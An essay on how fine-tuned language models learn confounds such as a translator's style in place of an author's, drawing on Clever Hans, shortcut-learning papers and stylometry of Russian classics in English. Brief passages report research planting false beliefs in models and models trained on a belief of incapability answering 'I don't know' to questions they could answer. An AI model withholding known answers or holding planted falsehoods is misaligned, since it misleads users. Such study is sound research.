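# What a fine-tuned language model learned, and how its name can mislead

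## What a fine-tune's name claims, and why the training data may not support it

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose model on clinical notes, a software company might use its support tickets, and a hobbyist might use one writer's novels. People also call the resulting model a "fine-tune", and they usually name it after what its makers meant to teach it, such as "the medical model", "the polite model" or "the Dostoevsky model".

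Fine-tuning uses much the same procedure as the training that produced the original model. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is about 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program works out the gradient, the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters, and shifts the parameters a little so that the loss falls. It repeats these steps many times.

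This procedure does not separate the patterns a developer wants the model to learn from the other patterns in the text. Learning any pattern that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, whether it is a novelist's interest in guilt, a translator's favourite adverbs, or the line breaks left by a scanner.

Someone can call a model "the Dostoevsky model" just to say which books it was trained on, but most people who use such a name also mean that the model writes as it does because of Dostoevsky. The training text may not support that causal claim, because every page of an English edition of Dostoevsky is also a sample of the translator's English.

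The *intended content* of a fine-tune is what its makers chose the training text to teach. A *confound* is a feature of the training text that occurs together with the intended content, so that either could explain what the model does. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data by using a confound and fails where the confound is absent. *Misattribution* occurs when people credit a change in the model to the intended content when another feature of the data produced it.

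### The horse and the stars

The best-known misattribution of this kind concerns a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolmaster, believed he had taught Hans to read, do sums and tell musical notes apart. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf correctly found no trickery.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse usually answered wrongly when nobody present knew the answer. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, but 29 out of 31 when they repeated each sum with the total known to them. In tests with large blinders, he was right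 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

Questioners bent forward slightly after asking and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14.

The horse was meant to learn arithmetic, but the questioner's posture was a confound, and the horse learned the shortcut of tapping until the questioner's head went up. In 1904, before these experiments, the newspaper *Frankfurter Zeitung* had guessed that "what the horse really learned by this wearisome process was something quite different".

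A control that removes only part of a confound can look like proof of the ability being tested. The first blinders used on Hans were too small, and in many trials nobody could tell whether he had peered round them. Von Osten counted those doubtful trials as "questioner not seen", found about half the answers correct, and concluded that the horse could manage without visual signs.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of the same pattern in neural networks. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the stars and moons are moved elsewhere, because it had sorted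 the pictures by location.

At least three rules classify the training pictures correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). New test pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three still work on them. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers can show that. Which rule a network learns depends on its design as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and they note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have learned the location rule.

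"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts a rule from animal psychology: never attribute to a high-level ability what shortcut learning can adequately explain. This seems right as a default for fine-tunes, although some do learn more than the surface of their training text.

### Why a low loss does not settle it

The maker of a fine-tune can nearly always measure its loss on the training text and on passages held back from the same source. But held-back chapters of a translated novel have the same translator as the training chapters. They therefore contain the same confound, and a low loss on them is no evidence about which feature the model uses.

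Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no "a" follows a "b". The researchers then gave the model openings like "abaa", which already break the ordering rule, and checked whether it would still make the counts match. It did so 43.7% of the time. They trained two more models with an extra signal, helpful in one case and harmful in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the counting rule. Openings like "abaa" never occur in the training distribution, so what a model does with them doesn't affect the loss.

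Large models show something similar on ordinary text. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about the self: that it is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each item, one per belief. They measured how far the models' choices moved towards the trained belief on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

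One part of the study used the same sentences in four different framings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on held-out text fell by a similar amount in all four, between 1.50 and 1.70. But the movement towards the trained belief was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in a thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. In Qwen3-8B, training fitted the worksheet version best, yet that version spread least.

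### A worked example with two features

Simple arithmetic shows how credit can go to the wrong feature while the fit is perfect. Suppose that a model has only two inputs, one for the author and one for the translator, and that the two always occur together. The author feature has the value 1. The translator feature has the value 3, because the translator's habits show in every sentence and the author's less often. The model multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results, and must output 1:

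(author weight × 1) + (translator weight × 3) = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit it exactly, with zero loss. For example, the effect could be attributed entirely to the author, with weights of 1 and 0, or entirely to the translator, with weights of 0 and 1/3.

Training that starts from zero finds the pair 0.1 and 0.3. With squared error, the gradient is the current error multiplied by the inputs, so every step changes the two weights in the proportion 1 to 3. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go to 0.05 and 0.15 (output 0.5), then to 0.075 and 0.225 (output 0.75), and eventually settle at 0.1 and 0.3. The author feature then contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of the output, and the translator feature contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

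Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the general rule that when gradient descent fits a linear model of this kind perfectly, it reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting point. In fine-tuning, the starting point is never zero. If the author weight begins at 0.5, for example because the author already appeared in the model's original training data, the same procedure ends with weights of 0.55 and 0.15.

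The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also matters. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) proves a formula that covers this case, and it gives equal weights, 0.25 and 0.25, when Adam starts from zero. Qu, Huang and Horvath derived the same solution for a simplified stand-in for Adam in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Their formula for Muon, a newer optimizer, gives 0.1 and 0.3 again.

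| How the weights arise | Author weight | Translator weight | Output, both present | Output, author only | Output, translator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, all credit to the author | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set by hand, all credit to the translator | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Adam from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gradient descent from 0.5 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

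All five models are indistinguishable when both features are present. When the features are separated, the model from plain gradient descent outputs 0.1 for the same author in another translator's words and 0.9 for a different author in the familiar translator's words. Calling it "the author model" would mislead anyone who wanted to use it on either kind of text.

The lopsided split above requires features that never separate, but nonlinear networks can favor the easier feature even when the two sometimes do. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which two features varied partly independently. Linear models relied on each feature roughly as much as they should, but adding a single nonlinear layer brought back the bias, and deeper networks had more of it. When one feature was easy enough to extract, the networks preferred it to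 a harder one that predicted the answer better. Language models are deep and nonlinear, so an occasional passage from a second translator may not be enough to protect against the shortcut.

### Why surface features often come first

In fine-tuning, the easy features tend to be topic and style. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, separated these from factual knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, the biomedical database. To see what had changed, they had ChatGPT rewrite a thousand abstracts, altering only the topic, the style or the facts in each rewrite. For example, an abstract on a rare tumour could become one on financial fraud with the same structure, one that gave the same findings in casual speech, or one that was equally academic but had false facts. The difference in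 loss between an original and its rewrite measures how strongly the model favours the original's topic, style or facts.

Topic and style made up most of the improvement on PubMed text, and facts contributed a small part. The preference for biomedical topics and academic style appeared within the first 1,000 to 10,000 documents, mostly in the opening tokens of a text. The models acquired it almost as well when fine-tuning could adjust only a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters. They learned facts slowly and needed far more adjustable parameters to do so. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) strengthened the topic and style preferences but not the factual ones.

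A model may learn something substantial from content that accounts for only a small share of the loss. A drug dose may occupy one token in a two-hundred-token abstract, while academic phrasing affects nearly all of them. Zhang and Wu also concede that the split between content and style is approximate, since technical terms belong to both. Still, their findings make a falling loss weaker evidence that a medical fine-tune has learned medicine.

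The models in that study are old now, but later work with other methods suggests the same thing, with complications. *LensLapse* (2026) uses a handful of prompts to track a very small model, Pythia-70M, through its original training. The right completion first ranked highest at step 1,000 for a piece of code, at steps 2,000 and 3,000 for idiom and grammar, at step 8,000 for Tokyo as Japan's capital, and at step 32,000 for a prompt whose answer is "Washington".

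A model can learn a fact and still fail to give it when asked in a different form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw some facts in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B", while the other saw the same facts only as statements. Both then received identical training on new facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y". When asked for the new facts in that form, both were right more than 99% of the time, and finer measures showed no detectable difference in how well they had learned them. When the request was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy that had seen varied forms was right 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%.

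The researchers then repeated the first stage of training with wrong answers, pairing every country with another country's capital. Average accuracy on two unfamiliar request forms was still 68%, compared with 1% after training on statements alone and 98% after training on correct facts in five forms. A large part of what the model learned in the first stage therefore did not depend on whether the answers were true. The wrong-answer text used only one form, so the gap between 68% and 98% does not isolate the effect of correct answers.

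### Three things "learned" can mean

The copy that scored 0.0% learned the capitals by one test but not by another. In this field, "learned" can mean at least three things: the model gives the information as an answer when asked, acts on it in new situations, or represents it internally.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested all of these on false facts they had planted in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Whether the model states the claim is the easiest to check. They asked open questions, then asked again after telling the model that its fine-tuning had contained something false, or while a second model argued against the claim. To test whether the model acts on the claim, they set tasks that never mention it, such as writing the code for a smart oven. To test internal representation, they used a probe, a simple classifier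 trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as truth, and checked whether it classified the planted claim as true or false.

A model can use a false fact in tasks without holding to it under pressure or representing it internally as real knowledge. This happened when the fact appeared only in the model's instructions. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of varied synthetic documents did better on all three for most facts, but not for absurd ones. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems but still identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

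What a model says about itself is especially weak evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds that models' self-descriptions are largely unrelated to ratings of their behaviour. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-description correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour does little to solve this. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), it improves the model's predictions of that behaviour but also changes the behaviour, so the predictions partly describe the model as it was before tuning.

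A model can act on a trained belief in ways that go well beyond the training text. In the study of reactions to everyday events, Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the belief of being incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions they had answered correctly. The training text, such as a complaint about a late bus, didn't mention factual questions. Describing those models as "trained on gloomy small talk" would have left out the change that mattered most to a user.

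### Crossed designs and control runs

There are two basic remedies. In a *crossed design*, the experimenter independently varies two features that normally occur together. In the worked example, this means adding texts with the author but not the translator (output 1) and texts with the translator but not the author (output 0). The only weights that fit all the texts are then 1 for the author and 0 for the translator. Crossing the training data changes what the model learns. An experimenter can also cross only the test material, as Zhang and Wu do with their rewritten abstracts, to find out what the model has already learned.

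Wu and colleagues crossed their training data by having every situation answered from each of the six beliefs, so the choice of events could not explain any difference between the resulting models. This let them compare three accounts of what such training does. If a model picks up only wording, its answers to other kinds of question should change in no particular direction. If it picks up a gloomy or cheerful tone, all the negative or all the positive beliefs should rise together. If it picks up the belief, that belief should rise most. The trained belief rose most in five of the six cases, although tone accounted for part of the change. The exception was "unlovable". Training on it raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Clinicians sorting the questionnaire's replies without the key also confused these two more than any other negative pair. Still, naming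 that model "unlovable" after its training set would have been slightly wrong, and the researchers could tell only by making the crossed comparison.

A *control run* is a second fine-tuning in which the experimenter removes, scrambles or replaces only the supposed cause. Wu and colleagues trained three of their models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These controls chose "worthy" replies 13.9 to 24.4 points more often than before training, although their data contained no message about worth. Training on the "worthy" belief added a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. Without the control runs, a reader would have credited the belief with the whole rise, but in many cases most of it came from fine-tuning on calm replies of any sort.

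Both remedies require extra training or extra text, which is one reason researchers also try to estimate the influence of single examples. An example's influence is how much the model's output would change if the example were removed or given more weight. A control run isolates only the effect of what differs between the two training sets. The four framings described above differ in layout as well as in whose thoughts they present, and the model's own thought record, though written in the first person, spread less than Sam's reported thoughts. Wu and colleagues therefore credit the stronger effect to sentences that the model produces as its own replies, not to the word "I".

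However, the confound is sometimes part of what the maker wanted. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Most English-speaking readers know Dostoevsky only through translators, and a publisher who orders a pastiche may want the translators' voice. A hospital may be happy with a model that writes like a medical journal.

The objection is right that if the maker wants the translator's English, it is part of the intended content and no longer a confound. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 are then fine for someone who will only ever use the two features together. But the maker has to decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise any shortcut can be declared welcome afterward. The consequences of the decision can be checked by having the model continue a newly translated letter. If it does this badly, a publisher who wants Dostoevsky as one translator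 rendered him should still be content, but a scholar who wants to know how Dostoevsky might have continued the letter should not be. The model's name would then be fair to the publisher but misleading to the scholar.

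## Models trained on one author's books: the author, the translator or the subject matter

Models trained on a single writer's books are cheap to make, and some imitate the writer well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, made one for each of thirty living authors. They compared the models' writing with imitations by 28 people from leading American MFA programmes (master of fine arts, the usual degree for novelists and poets there).

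The human writers and the models had the same assignment, to write up to 450 words in the style of a given author. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what should happen, drawn from a real passage by that author. In one half of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all long superseded) worked from this prompt alone, for 50 authors.

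The other half used fine-tuning. The researchers bought the thirty authors' complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained one copy of GPT-4o per author to turn the descriptions back into the passages, using an instruction that named the author. They kept the test passages out of the training data.

Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also read the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in voice and style.

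| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of picks | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI. The ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them, because the study divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. If readers pick the AI 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the human's are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives about 8.1. So an odds ratio of 8.16 means about three picks in four. (The shares for the prompted models in the table come from running this arithmetic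 backwards.)

Some of this large reversal may have little to do with any particular author, so it isn't clear evidence that each model learned its author. Prompted chatbots share a style heavy on clichés and explanation, which trained readers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained readers' verdicts on style and on quality correlated at 0.64 before fine-tuning and at 0.39 after it. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers had been marking the prompted excerpts down on both style and quality for sounding like AI. Training on any good novelist's books would presumably make a model sound much less like AI.

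A control run could show how much by fine-tuning a model on Jonathan Franzen, asking it to write like Han Kang, and measuring how far it closes the gap. The study has no such run, since readers judged each model only on its own author. At least one effect of training on a novelist is known to be general. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that such training improved models' recall of unrelated books, and that the choice of novelist hardly mattered.

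Some outputs suggest more specific learning too. The model trained on Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is profane and steeped in internet culture, described a character's underwhelming replies as "a turbocharged Like button". The Junot Díaz model mixed Spanish slang into its English, and trained readers liked it. So the models did not all drift towards one generic literary voice, but the researchers selected these examples for display. The test used only one excerpt from each model, so each author's score rests on a single passage. GPT-4o had also fixed grammar and awkward phrasing in that passage, so readers were judging its edits as well as the model's writing.

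### Han Kang in English

The thirty authors whose books were used for fine-tuning include Han Kang, who writes in Korean, Yoko Ogawa and Haruki Murakami, who write in Japanese, and Annie Ernaux, who writes in French. For these four, Chakrabarty and colleagues write that they used the same translator's work across all of an author's books, to keep the voice consistent. They don't mention a translator for Orhan Pamuk, who writes in Turkish and is also among the thirty.

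The statement doesn't fit the paper's list of training books for Murakami, which includes *Dance Dance Dance* (translated by Alfred Birnbaum), *After Dark* (Jay Rubin) and *Kafka on the Shore* (Philip Gabriel). The Murakami model's name is probably more accurate than the other models' names, because a habit that runs through all the books is unlikely to be one translator's.

If the statement does hold for Han Kang, all the books in her model's training data have the same translator, so the model's loss can't show whether it picked up her style or the translator's.

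The readers couldn't separate the author's style from the translator's either, because the real passage they saw was in English. For Han Kang, it came from Deborah Smith's translation of *The White Book* and describes a woman of 22 who gives birth alone in winter and loses the baby. The fine-tuned model's version includes the sentence "The cold from the earthen floor invaded her back." Judging whether that sounds like the original means comparing it with Smith's sentences as much as Han Kang's. A model that had learned only how Smith writes English could do very well on this test. The human imitators also worked from English excerpts, so they had the same handicap, if it is one.

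This matters if someone cites the result as evidence that GPT-4o can learn Han Kang's style, but it hardly affects the study's own purpose, which was to find out whether AI imitations could compete with the books people buy.

The study controls subject matter better because both excerpts in a pair follow the same summary. A model therefore can't gain an advantage by choosing a more typical scene, though it still can by adding typical details.

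### Does a translation keep the author's style?

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, provides some evidence of how much of an author's style remains in a translation for a model to learn. Its classic method relies on very common words, such as "the", "but" and "upon". Writers need these words whatever the subject, and they seldom think about how often they use them.

The best-known version is John Burrows's Delta, which *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) describes along with its many successors. The method expresses how often each common word occurs in a text as a number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. Suppose that novels in a collection use "upon" twice per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A disputed novel that uses it 2.6 times per thousand scores +1.2. If candidate A uses it 2.5 times (+1.0)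 and candidate B 1.5 times (−1.0), the disputed novel is 0.2 away from A and 2.2 away from B. Delta is the average of such differences over a few hundred words, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author.

Delta mostly sorts translated novels by author rather than by translator, even though the translator chose all the words it counts.

Rybicki (2009), in *Translation and Delta Revisited*, used ten Polish translations of Jane Austen by four translators, made between 1956 and 2006, and five translations of other writers by the same four translators. Delta matched the Austen novels to Austen in all nine cases, whoever had translated them. When Rybicki tried to match books to translators, he got at most 5 of 11 right.

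Rybicki ran the same kind of test on 21 of his own Polish translations. His translations of five John le Carré novels nearly always matched one another better than they matched his other work. In the two exceptions, Delta ranked Chuck Barris, who wrote *Confessions of a Dangerous Mind*, ahead of le Carré as the likeliest author of a le Carré novel. Rybicki says Barris's book can be read as a parody of a spy thriller. If so, some of what looks like le Carré's style in Polish may be common to spy stories.

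Translation seems to make an author's style less distinct. In *Tracing the invisible translator*, Wijers (2023) compared 32 books by the Swedish novelist Henning Mankell and ten by other Swedish writers with their Dutch translations, which were the work of 14 translators. The Swedish books grouped by author and genre. In Dutch, Mankell's books were much closer to those of the other writers, and Wijers takes this to mean that some of his traits were lost in translation.

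Identifying the translator requires other tools. Wijers had some success with Zeta, which looks for words that appear consistently in one group of texts but are rare or absent in another. It found a few favourite words of individual translators, but hardly any of the very common words that Delta depends on. Other researchers train classifiers on n-grams (short runs of adjacent words or letters). One example Wijers lists is Lynch and Vogel's *The translator's visibility* (2018), a study of translators' "fingerprints" in parallel translations from the same period.

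### Garnett's "till"

*The Invisible Translator Revisited* (Hoover, 2019) has the most useful tests for a model meant to write like Dostoevsky, because they use English translations of Russian classics and vary the author and the translator separately, at least in part. The classics are by Chekhov, Dostoevsky, Gogol, Tolstoy and Turgenev. Hoover took out pronouns and any word found in fewer than 40% of the texts, which removed most characters' names. He then gave two standard classifiers the frequencies of the most common remaining words.

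In the easier test, the classifiers were trained on 30 texts and tested on identifying the authors of 47 others. No work appeared in both sets, but the same translator could appear in both. One classifier was right 94.5% of the time and the other 96%. Hoover says these results would be strong even for untranslated texts.

For a stricter test, he chose the texts so that no author had the same translator in both the training and test sets. Classifiers that learned Chekhov from one person's translations, for example, had to recognise him in someone else's. Accuracy fell only to 85.8% and 87.6%. The rule also allowed a translator to appear in training under one author and in the test under another, in which case the translator's habits would favour the wrong author.

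The percentages rest on less data than they seem to. Hoover ran every test with twenty different lengths of word list, from 100 words to 2,000, and counted each run, so the 880 attributions in the stricter test come from 44 texts. But guessing among five authors would score far below 86%, so these translations clearly retain something of the author that doesn't depend on who translated them.

Hoover then tested whether the classifiers could identify a translator's work across different authors. He trained them on six Tolstoy translations by Constance Garnett, who translated much of Russian literature into English around the start of the twentieth century, and five Dostoevsky translations by Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky, who began publishing theirs around 1990. The test texts were by other authors: Chekhov, Goncharov and Turgenev in Garnett's English, and Gogol in Pevear and Volokhonsky's.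 The classifiers identified the right translator 81.2% and 93.9% of the time.

This test is weaker than it looks because all its Pevear and Volokhonsky texts are by Gogol and all its Garnett texts are by other writers. A classifier could have sorted them correctly without detecting the translator if Gogol reads more like Dostoevsky than like Tolstoy, and Chekhov and Turgenev read more like Tolstoy. Dostoevsky learned a great deal from Gogol, which supports the first condition, and the second is plausible.

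Hoover's last analysis deals with most of this problem. He used Zeta to list the words that distinguish Garnett's Chekhov and Turgenev from Pevear and Volokhonsky's Dostoevsky and Tolstoy. He first removed more than 4,000 words, including names, spellings that differ between Britain and America, and Garnett's hyphenated "to-day" and "to-morrow". He then tested the list on Gogol translations by Garnett and by Pevear and Volokhonsky, often of the same work. Garnett's Gogol landed near her other translations, and Pevear and Volokhonsky's landed near theirs. Since the author and often the story were the same, the difference came from the translators.

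Garnett writes "till" where Pevear and Volokhonsky write "until", though either word fits the Russian. She also favors "fancy", "upon" and "scarcely", while they favor "maybe", "everyone" and contractions such as "I'll" and "you're". Some other words on the lists are harder to attribute to the translator. Garnett's list includes "drawing-room", "sky" and "shoulders", which may come partly from Chekhov's and Turgenev's scenes.

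A classifier has to output one author or one translator, but a language model fine-tuned on Garnett's Dostoevsky can learn both. Her pages contain patterns that other translators' versions of Dostoevsky share, and the model can lower its loss by learning them. It can also lower its loss by learning Garnett's own habits, such as writing "till".

We also can't infer from Hoover's percentages how a model would divide its learning between the author and the translator. A classifier works with averages over a whole book, but the training loss depends on every token, so a habit that is useless for telling five authors apart may still help to predict thousands of tokens. The two-feature example in the previous section gave the translator three times the author's value. After reading Rybicki and Hoover, I think that ratio is too high for very common words, but nobody has measured the right ratio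 for a language model's loss.

### The author or the subject

Tolstoy's novels share subjects such as officers, estates and balls, as well as a style. A list of 2,000 common words can include "horse" and "prince", so Hoover's classifiers may have relied partly on subject matter to identify the author.

Even very short word lists can reflect topic. Wang's survey argues that no feature of style is inherently independent of topic, and that researchers have to check each combination of feature, method and test. It cites a study of two writers in a Greek newspaper, in which four of ten frequent function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but") varied significantly with topic. In another experiment it covers, the score of a classifier based on three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the domains of the training and test texts.

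Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with language models in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They avoided translations by using eight authors who wrote in English: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author, they trained a very small GPT-2 model from scratch on about 643,000 tokens, holding one book back, and repeated this ten times with different random choices. Every time, the model trained on the held-back book's author had the lowest loss on that book.

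That perfect score could come from the author's style or from the author's favourite subjects. Two of the eight help to separate these, because Thompson took over the Oz series after Baum's death. Their Oz books share a world and many characters. The models trained on those books still told the two writers apart, and they did so again on one book by each that had nothing to do with Oz. The Baum model had the lower loss on Baum's, and the Thompson model on Thompson's. So for this pair, at least, the models learned something about the writer that carried over to a new subject. (They also gave the disputed fifteenth Oz book, published under Baum's name, to Thompson, as scholars now do.)

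Stropkay and colleagues then trained new models on masked versions of the books. In one version, they replaced every function word with a placeholder, leaving the vocabulary and subject matter. In another, they replaced every content word, leaving only the function words. In a third, they replaced every word with a label for its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". They counted a model as having learned its author if its loss was reliably lower on that author's held-out books than on other authors' books.

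The models learned 6 of the 8 authors from content words alone, 5 from function words alone, and 3 from parts of speech alone. These counts appear to depend on a strict threshold (p below 0.001). At the more usual 0.05, they would be 7, 6 and 4. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that subject matter counts for more than grammar.

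The totals hide differences between individual authors. The models recognised Austen very well from her content words but not at all from her function words, while Thompson was easier to recognise from function words. They failed to recognise Melville in any of the three masked tests, although the models trained on his full text did so easily, so recognising him must have depended on a combination of different kinds of words. Neither "style" nor "content" alone therefore describes what the models learned from every author.

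Masking shows only that a feature is sufficient for a small model that has no other information. A model with the full text might rely on something else. A fine-tuned model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about Austen, whereas these small models started with none.

### The Dennett model

The subject matter is the main reason to model a philosopher. Someone who builds a model of Daniel Dennett, who argued for a materialist account of the mind, presumably wants it to reproduce his views as well as his phrasing. Dennett wrote in English, so his original books don't mix a translator's style with his own.

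*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, on Dennett's works. Dennett and the model each answered the same ten philosophical questions. The study used four of the model's answers to each question, without picking the best. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

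People who knew Dennett's work well chose his answer 51% of the time, about four times as often as a typical machine answer. The other 49% of their choices were spread over four machine answers, or about 12% each. One can read the 51% as a success for the model, since these people were wrong half the time, but that reading overlooks that they had five answers to choose from.

The test can't show whether the experts went by Dennett's ideas or his voice, because both could inform the single choice it asked for. An expert might reject an answer because Dennett would never hold that view or would never put it that way. Some clues had nothing to do with philosophy, such as the familiar first names "Dave" and "Jerry". The paper warns that the model's answers could copy Dennett's style but differ greatly from his views.

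I think the result is better evidence that the model learned Dennett's voice than that it learned his ideas. To fool an expert, an answer must sound like Dennett and contain nothing he would obviously deny. A vague answer to a broad question can do that without expressing much of a view. To test for ideas separately, a skilled writer could put Dennett's real position into flat textbook prose and an opponent's position into Dennett's prose. Experts would then judge whether Dennett would agree with each answer and, separately, whether it sounds like him. Another test would be to rewrite all five answers in the same plain style and score the model's answers on agreement alone. If the experts still confused the model with Dennett, its name would be accurate in the sense that philosophers care about.

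### A crossed design for a translated author

Existing translations make it possible to test separately for the influence of a novelist and a translator. Garnett translated both Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, and so did Pevear and Volokhonsky. A researcher would fine-tune four copies of the same model, one for each combination of author and translator, on equal amounts of text with identical settings, and repeat each run a few times with different random seeds. The instruction should not name the author, because the name alone can elicit what the model learned before fine-tuning.

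The test then runs each of the four models on passages of all four kinds, from works that none of them trained on. It measures the gain, which is how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on a passage compared with the original model. Here is what different hypotheses predict for the model trained on Tolstoy in Garnett's English.

| What the model learned | Tolstoy, Garnett | Tolstoy, Pevear and Volokhonsky | Dostoevsky, Garnett | Dostoevsky, Pevear and Volokhonsky |
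|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the author | High gain | High gain | Low gain | Low gain |
| Only the translator | High gain | Low gain | High gain | Low gain |
| Both | Highest gain | Medium gain | Medium gain | Lowest gain |
| Only how Russian novels in English tend to sound | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain |

As an invented example, the gains from left to right might be 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.06. The average would be 0.26 for Tolstoy and 0.10 for Dostoevsky, so the author accounts for a difference of 0.16. It would be 0.22 for Garnett and 0.14 for Pevear and Volokhonsky, so the translator accounts for 0.08. "The Tolstoy model" would then be a fair name, with a footnote mentioning Garnett. One model isn't enough for this conclusion, since Tolstoy might be easier to predict after training on any novel. Averaging over all four models cancels that out, because two of them were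 trained on Dostoevsky.

The table has no row for subject matter, which needs a separate test. One could give all four models the same short scene summaries, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, and include some scenes that neither novelist could have written, such as a queue at an airport. If a model learned Tolstoy's style, a classifier should find traces of him in both its battle scenes and its airport scenes, but if it learned only his subjects, the traces should appear only in the battle scenes. To keep the translators from affecting the result, one should train the author classifier on translations by other people, as in Hoover's stricter test. One could train the translator classifier on the two English versions of Gogol.

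The single words on Hoover's lists allow an even simpler check. One can measure whether training on Garnett's Tolstoy raised the probability the model gives "till" where either "till" or "until" would fit, and whether it also did so in a sentence about an airport.

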